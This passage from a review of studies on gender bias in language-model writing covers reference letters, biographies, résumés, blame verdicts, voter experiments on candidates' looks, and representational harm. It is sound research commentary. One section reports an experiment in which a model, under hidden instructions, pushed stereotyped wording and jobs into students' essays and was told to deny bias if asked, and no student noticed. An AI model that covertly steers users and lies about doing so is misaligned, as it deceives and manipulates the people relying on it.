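The evidence on agency is stronger. A program labeled each sentence as agentic or communal, and both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men. The test statistics are 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. But such a statistic grows with the number of letters, so a small difference can produce a large value. If half of the letters were about women, the size of the gap in standard deviations is roughly:

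gap ≈ test statistic × √(2 ÷ letters per gender)

This gives 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, so the letters for women and men overlap heavily, and a reader could not guess the gender from the agency of one letter. The real gap may be larger, because the program made many mistakes and random mistakes make a gap look smaller.

Wan and colleagues also argue that the models amplify bias when they invent things. They took the sentences that the biography did not support and tested whether these were less agentic than the whole letter for women and more agentic for men. The invented sentences about women were less agentic. For men, the p-value was 1.00 in both models, which in a one-sided test like this means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were less agentic too.

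The same thing happened with formality and positive tone. In each model, the invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders. This is probably because the biography supplies the achievements, and the model fills the remaining space with remarks about what the person is like to work with. The invented sentences may still widen the gender gap, but these tests don't show that they do.

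### Agentic and communal sentences

For a larger test, Wan and Chang first built a better tool for recognizing agency (*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, 2024). They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and two people checked the labels. A BERT model trained on these 3,724 sentences labeled 91.7 percent of test sentences correctly, while the program from the 2023 study scored 66.5 percent. Counting words from a list scored 46.7 percent, partly because a sentence can express drive or care without using any listed word.

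The 5,400 prompts asked for biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. Each prompt gave a gender, a race and details such as a name and an occupation or department, and the model invented the rest. The three models were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. For each text, Wan and Chang subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones, then compared the results for men and women.

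All three models used more agentic language for men than for women, and this difference appeared within each racial group. In their reviews of professors, ChatGPT and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black women.

The scale makes these differences look bigger than they are. Every sentence is either agentic or communal, so replacing one communal sentence in a hundred with an agentic one changes the score by two points. Mistral's reviews of White professors differed by 7.0 points between men and women, or only about 3.5 agentic sentences per hundred. For ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, the difference was about 2.8 sentences per hundred.

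### Comparisons with human writing

Wan and Chang conclude that the models are more biased than people. They compared the models' biographies with biographies of real people, and the models' reviews with students' reviews from the website RateMyProfessors. In both kinds of human text, descriptions of men were more agentic than descriptions of women. But a model produced the largest gap for each kind of text, and for reviews that gap was much larger than the human one.

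This comparison is imperfect because the students were reacting to professors who had taught them, whereas the models were writing about invented people with only a name and a department. For the biographies, Wan and Chang sampled equal numbers of women and men within each profession, but they could not match the women's careers to the men's.

Wan and Chang found no large public collection of reference letters, so for comparison they used the letters that models had written from full biographies in the 2023 study. These showed a much smaller gender gap than the letters written from a few details. Because the comparison includes no human-written letters, it can't be used to judge human referees, but it suggests that a model relies less on gender when it has a detailed record to work from. That could matter for well-known public figures.

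Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) compared ChatGPT with people more directly, looking at how each portrayed the warmth and competence of women and men in ratings, stories and images. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, ChatGPT's output showed larger gender-stereotypical differences than the human material. This is amplification in the strict sense, and it applies to warmth and competence rather than agency alone. Lee gives no figures, so it is unclear how much larger the differences were, or whether they were as strong in stories as in ratings.

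### Attempts to correct the wording

The simplest correction is to ask for fairness. Wan and Chang added an instruction to every prompt: "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race." They then measured how much the agency scores still varied between groups. These are the scores for gender, where 0 means no difference:

| Model | Biographies, before and after | Reviews, before and after | Letters, before and after |
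|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38.1 → 29.6 | 22.3 → 15.5 | 43.6 → 3.2 |
| Mistral | 60.3 → 19.0 | 36.6 → 122.5 | 59.1 → 69.9 |
| Llama 3 | 37.1 → 34.7 | 68.3 → 10.8 | 44.9 → 23.7 |

Wan and Chang stress that the instruction often makes bias worse, but for gender alone it lowered the score in seven of the nine cases. The increases were mostly in the scores for race and for combinations of race and gender. In ChatGPT's letters, for example, the score for race rose from 8.0 to 51.4. The scores are variances, which square the differences, so they exaggerate changes in both directions. The gender score for ChatGPT's letters fell about fourteenfold, but the underlying difference shrank less than fourfold.

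The instruction is still unreliable. It more than tripled the score for Mistral's reviews and in some cases reversed the bias. ChatGPT's reviews of White professors favored men by 5.6 points without the instruction and women by 16.8 points with it. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, the gap in favor of men grew from 3.4 points to 18.7.

Wan and Chang suspect that the models don't understand what fair language would be. The task may also be impossible as they set it, because equal treatment can only be judged across many letters, and a model writes each letter without access to the others. A model told to avoid bias against women can only make the woman in that letter sound more forceful, with no information about how much is needed.

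In a later version of *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2025) propose rewriting the text instead. The model writes as usual, the agency classifier picks out the communal parts, and only those parts may be revised. They report that this works better and more reliably than the instruction.

An advantage of rewriting is that it acts on what the text says. But a method that targets communal sentences treats warmth as the problem, and some of those sentences may be deserved. For example, a teacher's patience is relevant to a review of her teaching. A system aiming for equal treatment could also add missing praise of men's kindness or women's achievements. If the same classifier both chooses the sentences and scores the result, a good score may partly mean that the rewriting is tuned to the classifier, so human readers' judgments would be a better test.

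### More women, described differently

Newer models often make an invented professional a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story whose main character had one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, and software inferred the character's gender from the name. Across the models, women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up at least 80 percent in only five.

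GPT-2 XL, an older model without chat training, wrote about men in 82 percent of its stories. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that chat training caused the shift toward women. The models differ in many other ways, but this explanation fits the results for OLMo 3, where the odds of a female worker rose with each stage of later training. The shift was already visible in an earlier version of ChatGPT. Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* found that almost all the hairdressers in its stories were women, but so were almost all the doctors, while many blue-collar workers were still men.

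The "same stereotypes" in the title of Chen and colleagues' study concern jobs. The models' ranking of occupations from most female to most male was closer to people's stereotypes than to American employment figures. The difference was tiny for GPT-4o, whose rank correlation was 0.57 with the stereotypes and 0.54 with employment. This means it put roughly 78 percent of occupation pairs in the same order as the stereotypes and 77 percent in the same order as the employment figures. The difference was larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 and 0.34). The study does not examine how the stories describe the women.

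In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender, and identified each person's gender from pronouns and titles. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and women made up a larger share of the people described than of US workers in those occupations.

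The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. For GPT-4o mini's engineers, "empowered" and "young" were typical of women, and "startup" and "technical" of men. To compare whole lists, they used a score based on word embedding:

distance from list A to list B = the average distance from each word in A to the nearest word in B

score = distance to the women's reference list − distance to the men's reference list

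The reference lists come from separate texts whose prompts stated the gender. A negative score means that a list resembles the model's writing when it is asked for a woman. In every occupation and model tested, the words for women were closer to the women's reference list than the words for men were. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5. Leaving gender out of a prompt therefore does not remove the stereotype, because the model assigns a gender and writes accordingly.

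Mickel and colleagues also sorted the words into 1,500 groups by meaning. Almost 90 percent of the groups were at least 50 percent more common for one gender, but this figure shows little because the researchers had selected words that were typical of one gender. The 30 groups that recurred across occupations in all three models are more informative. Those typical of women included words related to empathy, passion, yoga, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. A group with "sports" and "basketball" was typical of men. Another group, with "woman" and "female", had no male equivalent, which matches the "female CEO" labels in chatbot answers about executives.

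This is good evidence on warmth, at least for empathy. The awards make it harder to draw a simple conclusion about competence, since a prestigious prize is a sign of ability. But Mickel and colleagues argue that stories of inspiring, prizewinning women present success as a matter of individual effort and draw attention away from the obstacles women face. That is a reasonable concern about thousands of texts, but mentioning a prize hardly makes a single biography biased, and leaving out women's prizes would be worse.

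The stereotypes they highlight do not include looks. These newer models seem to use "empathy" and "passion" where GPT-3 used "beautiful" and "gorgeous". But the prompts also changed, and a request for an engineer's biography is less likely to lead to remarks about beauty than a sentence that starts with "She was very".

Because the models invented these people, the study cannot separate the models' choice of words from the life stories they made up. If a model has a woman engineer work with underserved communities, it will describe her with words about advocacy. The researchers could rerun the test with each biography's facts fixed and only the gender changed. If "advocate" disappeared from the women's list, the stereotype would lie in the lives the model invents, and it would affect a politician with a known career less.

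### Who gets the blame

Favorable stereotypes can also affect a model's judgments. Sharma and colleagues took 11,270 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict with one other person and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the storyteller's and the other person's gender. Four models then judged whether the storyteller was to blame.

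| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favored women | Net shift toward women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 points |

Some verdicts would change if a model read the same post again. When the researchers repeated a sample of requests, 90 to 99 percent of the answers agreed with the majority verdict, depending on the model. But random changes should favor women and men equally often, so they cannot explain shares of 64 and 73 percent. The last column subtracts the changes that favored men and is the best guide to the overall effect.

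The other person's gender mattered more than the storyteller's. Making the storyteller a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, while making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of rent and student debt. Three of the four models excused him when the partner was a man and blamed him when the partner was a woman.

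A ninefold increase in odds is compatible with a net shift of about 5 points because the odds describe an individual post, and most posts are too clear-cut for the outcome to change. If the odds of blame are 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine still leaves the storyteller almost certain to be excused.

The result in the example could have another cause, since changing the partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one. The four versions help separate the two causes, because when a woman tells the story, the same change turns a mixed-sex couple into a same-sex one, and the models still became more likely to blame the storyteller. The main weakness is errors in the rewriting. In a check of 50 versions, 8 percent failed to express the storyteller's intended gender, which probably makes the effect of that gender look somewhat smaller than it is.

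Sharma and colleagues connect the result to a finding from psychology that people rate women more favorably than men on social and moral qualities. This is close to the warmth stereotype and can go along with seeing women as needing protection. Dolan (2026), in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, describes related research in which models judged violence against women much more objectionable than violence against men. The models also attributed stereotypically masculine behavior to women too often, so newer models do not always follow the older stereotypes.

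These results concern verdicts and attributions. A model's verdicts could favor women in private disputes even if it described a woman minister in the same words as a male minister.

### No broad difference in German résumés

Leininger and colleagues found no consistent gender difference in agentic or communal words. They started from 30 anonymous profiles of real users of a German job-matching service, which contained answers about skills, experience and preferences but no name, age or gender. They combined each profile with 40 names, half women's and half men's, with equal numbers of German and Turkish names. Each woman shared a surname with one of the men, and everyone was 40 years old.

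GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 each turned the 1,200 combinations into résumés. The researchers counted the agentic and communal words in them, using German word lists published by the Technical University of Munich. These counts and the length of the résumés were similar for women and men across the model families.

The design is among the strongest in this area because every difference in the input comes from the name. The models had to fill in missing details, such as employers, so they could have invented better careers for the men, but any such difference did not show up in these word counts.

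The résumés for women and men still differed. The researchers removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, then trained a simple program to guess whether the original name was a woman's or a man's. Random guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 83 percent of the time for GPT-4o mini, 88 percent for Gemini and 67 percent for the middle-sized Qwen model. With German and Turkish names it did little better than chance.

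The most useful clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which ends in the word for "man", and Gemini often used *Profi* ("pro"). A plausible reason is that the female form *Fachfrau* is less common, so a model that avoids calling a woman a *Fachmann* uses the neutral word instead. The difference would then come mostly from German vocabulary rather than bias against women. In Qwen's résumés, "sport" and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented) were more typical of men, which is a more familiar stereotype, but these clues were weaker.

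Leininger and colleagues note that a hidden clue to gender does not prove discrimination, since an employer's software would also have to use it against someone. They advise applicants to leave their names out when they ask a model for help. This is more dependable than telling the model to be fair, because a model cannot respond to a gender that nothing in the request indicates. It does not work for a politician's biography, because the request has to name the politician.

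### Why the results differ

GPT-4o mini wrote both the German résumés and many of the English biographies in which Mickel and colleagues found clear gender differences, so the same model can produce either result. Newer models may be fairer than the ChatGPT of 2023, but that would explain little of the difference between the studies.

Language is another possible explanation. German has gender-neutral words such as *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker"), and a model writing about a job applicant may use them to avoid gendered terms. But EuroGEST covers 30 languages, including German, and most gender stereotypes appeared consistently across them. A model that writes German has therefore probably learned the stereotypes, even if they do not appear in a résumé.

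The word lists may also have been too coarse, since Wan and Chang found that such lists recognize agency in a sentence poorly. Leininger and colleagues compared the counts in graphs, where a gap like the one in the 2023 letters would be easy to miss. That gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by almost 90 percent. With 600 résumés for each gender from each model, a statistical test could probably have detected it. The null result is good evidence against a large difference but weaker evidence against a small one.

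The type of text seems the most likely explanation. Someone writing a reference has to say what a person is like, while a résumé lists what the person can do. Much of the vocabulary also came from the German profiles, where users had chosen their strengths from lists that included empathy and the ability to motivate others. If a profile lists empathy, the model will call both Ramona and Marcel empathetic, so the word won't add to any difference between their texts.

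Results from résumés written from less information support this. Reese (2025) reports on a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people and made the women younger and less experienced. In the German study, the age was fixed and the profiles included work experience, so the models had much less opportunity to do the same. The smaller gender gap in letters based on full biographies supports the same conclusion.

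A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give one current model the same profiles and ask for both a résumé and a reference letter, in both German and English, then score every text with word lists and a sentence classifier. If the gap appeared only in letters, the type of text would explain it. If it appeared only in English, the language would explain it. If the classifier found a gap in the résumés that the word lists missed, the null result would be due to the word lists. Adding a list of appearance words would take little extra work and would address the largest omission in the controlled studies.

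## What such descriptions do to readers and writers

Differences in a model's wording matter more if they change what people write or how they vote. Researchers have tested for both effects, but not with model-written descriptions of real politicians. In one experiment, students wrote about invented graduates with a chat model's help. In several others, voters read news stories about invented candidates.

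### Students writing with a model

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for a recent graduate, based on a short biography. Each of the four biographies had two versions that differed only in the graduate's name and pronouns. Every biography included two experiences that showed drive, such as winning a hackathon, and two that showed care for others, such as tutoring first-year students.

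Forty students wrote without AI. Another 41 used Llama 3.3, an open chat model, under neutral instructions, and 42 used the same model under biased ones. The students did not know that the experiment was about gender. The researchers then measured the share of agentic sentences in each essay with the classifier that Wan and Chang had built. The table also includes the essays that the model wrote alone:

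| Writer | Agentic sentences, essays about men | Agentic sentences, essays about women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral instructions | 61.0% | 59.1% | 2 |
| Model alone, biased instructions | 63.1% | 28.8% | 34 |
| Students without AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 12 |
| Students with the neutral model | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3 |
| Students with the biased model | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24 |

The biased model's wording carried over into the students' essays. The gap was twice as large among students who used the model as among those who wrote without AI, and the difference came from the essays about women. The model also affected career recommendations: 70 percent of the essays about women written with the biased model suggested a job that mostly women do, compared with 15 percent of those written with the neutral model. None of the 42 students reported anything unusual about the suggestions.

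Students could ask the model for a full draft and edit it, so the model may have written some of the stereotyped sentences itself. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the model changed how students think, but a reader of the essays would see the same text whether a student or the model wrote it.

The experiment is better evidence about deliberate misuse than about ordinary use. Its biased instructions described men as "naturally driven" and women as "naturally warm", and required the model to deny any bias if a student asked. A company that runs a writing tool could give a model such instructions without its users noticing. The neutral instructions also differed from ordinary use, because they directed the model not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs. No group used the model without any instruction about gender, so the results don't show whether its default wording would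 carry over.

Any default gap is probably much smaller than the one the biased instructions produced. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the reference letters that Wan and colleagues collected in 2023, compared with 1.9 for the biased model here. With about 20 essays per gender in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. By their formula, detecting a gap as small as the one in the letters would take about 250 essays per gender in each group.

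*Contaminated Collaboration* cites two other experiments, with mixed results. In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues found that bias did not carry over from a writing assistant into students' German peer reviews, but the assistant had no measurable bias. In 2026, Baumler and Daumé found that people kept writing stereotyped stories even when a model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

The students who wrote without AI also described men as more agentic than women, so a model might even narrow the gap. The researchers suggest that careful instructions could do this. The gap was smaller with the neutral model than without AI, but mainly because the essays about men were less agentic, and that drop could be due to chance. The essays about women were almost equally agentic in both cases.

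### Voters and candidates' looks

The main evidence on appearance words comes from experiments with news stories. Lake, Snell and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,500 likely voters in *An Examination of the Impact of Media Coverage of Women Candidates' Appearance*, a study done for two American groups that campaign against sexist coverage of women in politics. The voters read profiles of two invented candidates for Congress, and 49 percent supported Jane Smith while 48 percent supported Dan Jones.

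Each voter then received a news story about each candidate's position on an education bill. The story about Jones was always the same and did not describe his looks. The story about Smith had four versions, and a quarter of the voters received each one:

| Smith's appearance in the story | Support for Smith | Support for Jones |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 50% | 48% |
| Neutral: brown blouse, black skirt, modest pumps | 46% | 51% |
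| Positive: "fit and attractive", fashionable heels | 43% | 54% |
| Negative: heavy makeup, "fake, tacky nails" | 42% | 55% |

The compliments reduced Smith's support almost as much as the insults did. On average, the three descriptions also lowered the share of voters who saw her as in touch by 11 points, as likeable by 6 and as qualified by 5. When Smith responded that her appearance was not news, she recovered and led 52 to 45 percent.

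Each description reached only about 375 voters, so the differences between the three are uncertain. The 4-point drop after the neutral description could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all three descriptions, Smith's support was about 6 points lower than without a description, a slightly larger drop than chance would usually produce.

The larger problem is that no voter read about Jones's clothes. The survey suggests that a woman loses support when a story describes only her looks, but it cannot show whether a man would lose as much.

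Hayes, Lawless and Baitinger tested this in *Who Cares What They Wear?* (2014). According to HuffPost's *Female Politicians' Clothing*, 961 adults each read one of eight versions of an article about a candidate for Congress, either Susan Williams or Michael Stevenson. Two versions did not mention clothes. The other six put the candidate in a navy blue suit with a red scarf or tie, and described the outfit either neutrally, or as "fit and stylish", or as "disheveled and sloppy".

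Only the negative description lowered the candidate's ratings, because it made readers see the candidate as less professional. The effect was the same for the woman and the man, but with about 120 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. By a rough calculation, it could reliably detect a difference only if the woman's ratings fell by about half a standard deviation more than the man's.

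The two teams argued in public before the article appeared. Hayes and Lawless objected that Smith and Jones had different biographies and that few editors would print such descriptions. In reply, the campaign groups' joint project, Name It. Change It. (2013), pointed out that voters had split evenly before reading the stories and that the descriptions came from real press coverage.

The reply also argued that journalists seldom describe men in this way. The review by Van der Pas and Aaldering partly supports this, since it found that women politicians receive more attention to their looks. Even if an unflattering remark does the same damage to a woman as to a man, the candidate who receives more of them loses more. The experiment by Hayes and colleagues is good evidence against a large double standard among voters, but it does not measure the total harm from unequal coverage.

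Hayes and colleagues also argue that party, ideology and whether a candidate already holds the seat matter far more in real elections. That seems right, and it applies to both experiments, because voters who know almost nothing else about Jane Smith may give her shoes more weight than they would give a well-known senator's.

### Later experiments

Later research partly supports each side. Garrett reports in *Looks, not experience, affect the way some voters judge female political candidates* that the political scientist Mary-Kate Lizotte found that calling a woman candidate attractive lowered voters' ratings of her intelligence and competence. Men called attractive lost some trust, but the effect on women was much greater.

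Rohrbach, Aaldering and Van der Pas (2023), in *Gender differences and similarities in news media effects on political candidate evaluations*, combined 50 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In most comparisons, voters reacted in much the same way to women and men who received the same coverage. Looks, warmth and family were among the exceptions. The table gives the gap between women's and men's ratings in standard deviations, and a negative number means that women did worse:

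| Type of coverage | What voters judged | Gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, neutral | Vote preference | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.26 |
| Looks, positive | Vote preference | −0.37 | −0.63 to −0.10 |
| Looks, negative | Vote preference | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.72 |
| Warmth traits | Viability | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.14 |
| Children | Viability | −0.44 | −0.96 to 0.07 |

Viability covers whether voters think a candidate is qualified, effective and able to win. Insults about looks did not clearly hurt women more than men, which agrees with Hayes and colleagues. The result for compliments is closer to that of Lake and colleagues. It matters more for language models, because the appearance words typical of women in the models' output are often compliments, such as "beautiful" and "lovely".

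These gaps are differences in support between women and men who received the same kind of coverage, not between women described with and without a mention of their looks. They would therefore include any preference for men that voters already had. That preference probably accounts for little of the gap, because other experiments cited in the review found little open bias against women candidates.

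The evidence is firmer for warmth than for looks. The researchers calculated that the data favor a real gender gap in viability after warmth coverage by 167 to 1. For a gap in vote preference, the ratio is 12.5 to 1 after positive coverage of looks and 2.5 to 1 after neutral coverage of looks. Warmth coverage did not produce a gender gap in vote preference, so voters may have doubted a woman's chances without becoming less willing to vote for her.

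Coverage of looks, by contrast, produced no gender gap in ratings of character or competence on particular issues, which is hard to reconcile with Lizotte's result. According to *Are Women Politicians Kind and Competent?* (Rohrbach, 2024), two decades of research have produced conflicting findings on whether gender stereotypes reduce support for women politicians.

### Harm without a lost vote

A description can be unfair even if it doesn't change any votes. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when people unfairly lose an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm occurs when a system's output affects how people see a social group, and so the group's standing in society.

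Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, place part of the harm in the act of producing the text. They start from the idea that people do things with words, such as make requests or promises. A stereotyping statement presents members of a group as alike and different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging. In their view, this reinforces an unequal social order as soon as a system produces the statement, whether or not it changes a reader's beliefs. They explicitly include flattering stereotypes, such as those that glorify women while keeping them in a traditional role.

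This argument makes the harm partly a matter of definition, because if the harm occurs as soon as the text exists, no experiment with readers could disprove it. The definition is also hard to apply to a single profile. Calling one senator kind does not imply that women are kind, and the stereotype may be visible only across thousands of biographies. A label like "female CEO", which chatbots used for women executives, is an easier case because it marks the woman's gender within a single answer.

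CAWP's *The Objectification of Women in Politics and Why it Matters* proposes that talk about a woman politician's looks makes people see her as less warm and less competent, and so as less fully human. The lower ratings of Jane Smith's likeability and qualifications fit this idea, but the 50 combined experiments showed no such effect on trait ratings that was specific to women.

People may also feel harmed without changing their views. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed participants image search results that contained mistakes. Some mistakes matched a stereotype, such as falsely finding an oven in a picture of a woman, while others went against one or had nothing to do with gender. Participants, especially women, found the stereotypical mistakes more harmful, but these mistakes hardly changed their beliefs, attitudes or behavior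 in the short term.

This gives some support for counting offense as a separate harm. But a false label differs from an accurate remark about a minister's elegant suit, so the result may not apply to biographies. Feelings can also be a poor guide to fairness. Men found it more harmful when the search tool wrongly linked men with cosmetics than when it made the same mistake about women. A developer who fixed only the most upsetting mistakes could therefore protect a gender norm.

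A word can be more common in descriptions of one gender without seeming stereotyped to readers, so word counts need to be checked against readers' judgments. When Wang and colleagues asked 80 people which of 80 objects they associated with women or men, nobody chose "keyboard" for either gender, although earlier researchers had treated it as a male stereotype.

A model that avoids insults could still put women at a disadvantage. Positive coverage of looks was associated with lower support for women than for men, and professors gave lower ratings to recommendation letters with more warmth words. The small size of the difference in wording is therefore a stronger reason to think it matters little than its friendly tone.

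It is harder to tell whether small differences in wording matter. Most experiments on voters or writers used a prominent description or a strongly biased model, while many gender gaps in models' ordinary output are modest. An extra warmth word in a long biography may have no measurable effect on one reader. Many such biographies could still affect how people see women in office, but only if the effects last and build up. Wang and colleagues measured immediate reactions, and the students wrote only one essay each, so neither experiment can show whether they do.
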